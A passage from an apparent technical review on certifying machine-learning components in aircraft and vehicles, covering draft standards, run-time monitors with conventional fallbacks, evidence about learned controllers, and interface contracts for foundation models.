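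SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues (2026) still describe the standard as in development. Until the final version is published and regulators recognise it, manufacturers cannot count on it to reduce the evidence they need.

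For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to AI and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. It works alongside ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, which allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. A conventional monitor with its own means of stopping the car can then carry the strictest requirement, while the function it supervises follows ordinary quality management. In principle, a monitor can therefore reduce the assurance required of a learned controller, but only for requirements that the monitor and fallback can meet without the controller.

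### Can a strong monitor replace evidence about the controller?

Cofer argued in 2020 that a run-time monitor can compensate for incomplete verification of a learned controller, at least for safety. According to Cofer, the learned component in the Collins taxiing system may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it prevents that behavior from affecting safety. This approach is practical because engineers know how to verify a small monitor and a conventional fallback, but not a large vision network. The possibly-perfect argument also supports Cofer's view, because the less likely the monitor is to contain a fault, the less the controller's failure rate matters.

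Grosvenor and colleagues go further and argue that learned components should never make the final decision on safety. In their design, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the decision. They state in their abstract that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". That claim is too strong, since they explain in their introduction that the documents include proposals, roadmaps and an unfinished standard, and do not form a single certification regime.

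One argument against relying on the monitor alone is that a worse controller triggers the fallback more often, which gives the fallback more chances to fail. Suppose the fallback fails once in 200 uses. If the controller triggers it once every 10,000 hours, the fallback fails at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. If a worse controller triggers it once every 10 hours, the rate rises to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, a thousand times as high, even though the monitor and fallback are the same.

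Wan and colleagues' guarantee, which applies to any controller, avoids this problem by requiring a proof that covers the fallback. The chance that this proof is wrong then counts only once, however often the fallback takes over. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether designers have such a proof or only a measured success rate. They may come close to having a proof for a drone that can hover safely in an empty field. For an emergency stop on a motorway, they are closer to having only a success rate, because the outcome also depends on the drivers behind.

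Engineers may also need evidence about the controller to build a good monitor. He and Schumann studied two neural networks for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The first had a small bias on one side of the line. The second did better there but made large errors when the aircraft was far to the opposite side. The complete system still taxied satisfactorily in simulation with either network because the steering controller tolerated the errors.

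He and Schumann used these results to design a monitor that switches to the other network when the active one performs badly, and to a conventional fallback when neither is good enough. Without knowing the networks' weaknesses, a designer could still have monitored the distance from the centre line, but could not have specified where the monitor should select each network.

Evidence about the controller can also reveal hazards that the monitor doesn't check for. In the spacecraft experiment described earlier, a learned controller drifted towards a laboratory wall, and the first safety filter had no constraint for walls. Even a monitor that works perfectly would miss a hazard that its designers left out.

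*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists seven main challenges that an industry group identified for certifying machine learning, including data quality, robustness and verifiability. The group expected most of the difficulty to lie in the learned component itself. Only the discussion of resilience deals with the surrounding system, where a monitor belongs.

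Relying on a monitor instead of evidence about the controller is well justified when the hazard is well defined, a proof covers the fallback, and false alarms do little harm. Even then, designers need to measure how often the controller triggers the fallback, because a machine that keeps stopping is of little use. When the fallback is risky or the list of hazards is incomplete, the safety argument should also include evidence about the controller.

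### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as one that interprets both images and text. Such a model cannot be repaired by policy cell, and current tools are far from able to formally verify the whole model. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose verifying the parts around it. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a research agenda that grew out of a specialist seminar, treats the foundation model as an assistant that does not control the machine directly.

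One design uses a foundation model to help turn camera images and other sensor data into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, positions and relationships. Conventional software can check this description and plan with it. A run-time layer built on the Simplex architecture supervises the learned controller.

Verification then concentrates on the interface between the learned and conventional parts. Zheng and colleagues want each interface to have a contract that lists the conditions under which the learned component should work, such as sensor quality and maximum delay, and the properties its output should have. A message reporting a pedestrian should also include the supporting evidence, where and when the detection is valid, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which it should be reliable. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded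 status.

For example, a message might place a pedestrian between 28 and 32 metres ahead, based on an image taken 0.1 seconds ago. A monitor could reject the message if the image is more than 0.2 seconds old, or if the pedestrian appears to have moved 20 metres since the previous message. If the message passes, the planner treats the pedestrian as 28 metres away. Engineers could prove that the planner keeps the car safe whenever the true distance lies within the stated range. That proof would still apply if a larger foundation model replaced the current one, provided the interface stayed the same.

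Foundation models could also help write the contracts, for instance by extracting requirements from documents or pointing out missing assumptions. Zheng and colleagues would not let the models approve the contracts. Engineers or conventional tools would have to check that each contract is consistent, can be satisfied by some behaviour, traces back to a system requirement, and matches how the system behaves.

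The hardest part to verify is whether the description matches the world. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the symbolic model. If the foundation model misses a pedestrian, it may produce a timely, consistent description of an empty road. That description would pass every check on format and timing, and the planner, working correctly from it, would not brake. Detecting the mistake would take another source of information, such as a radar that detects an object where the description has none.
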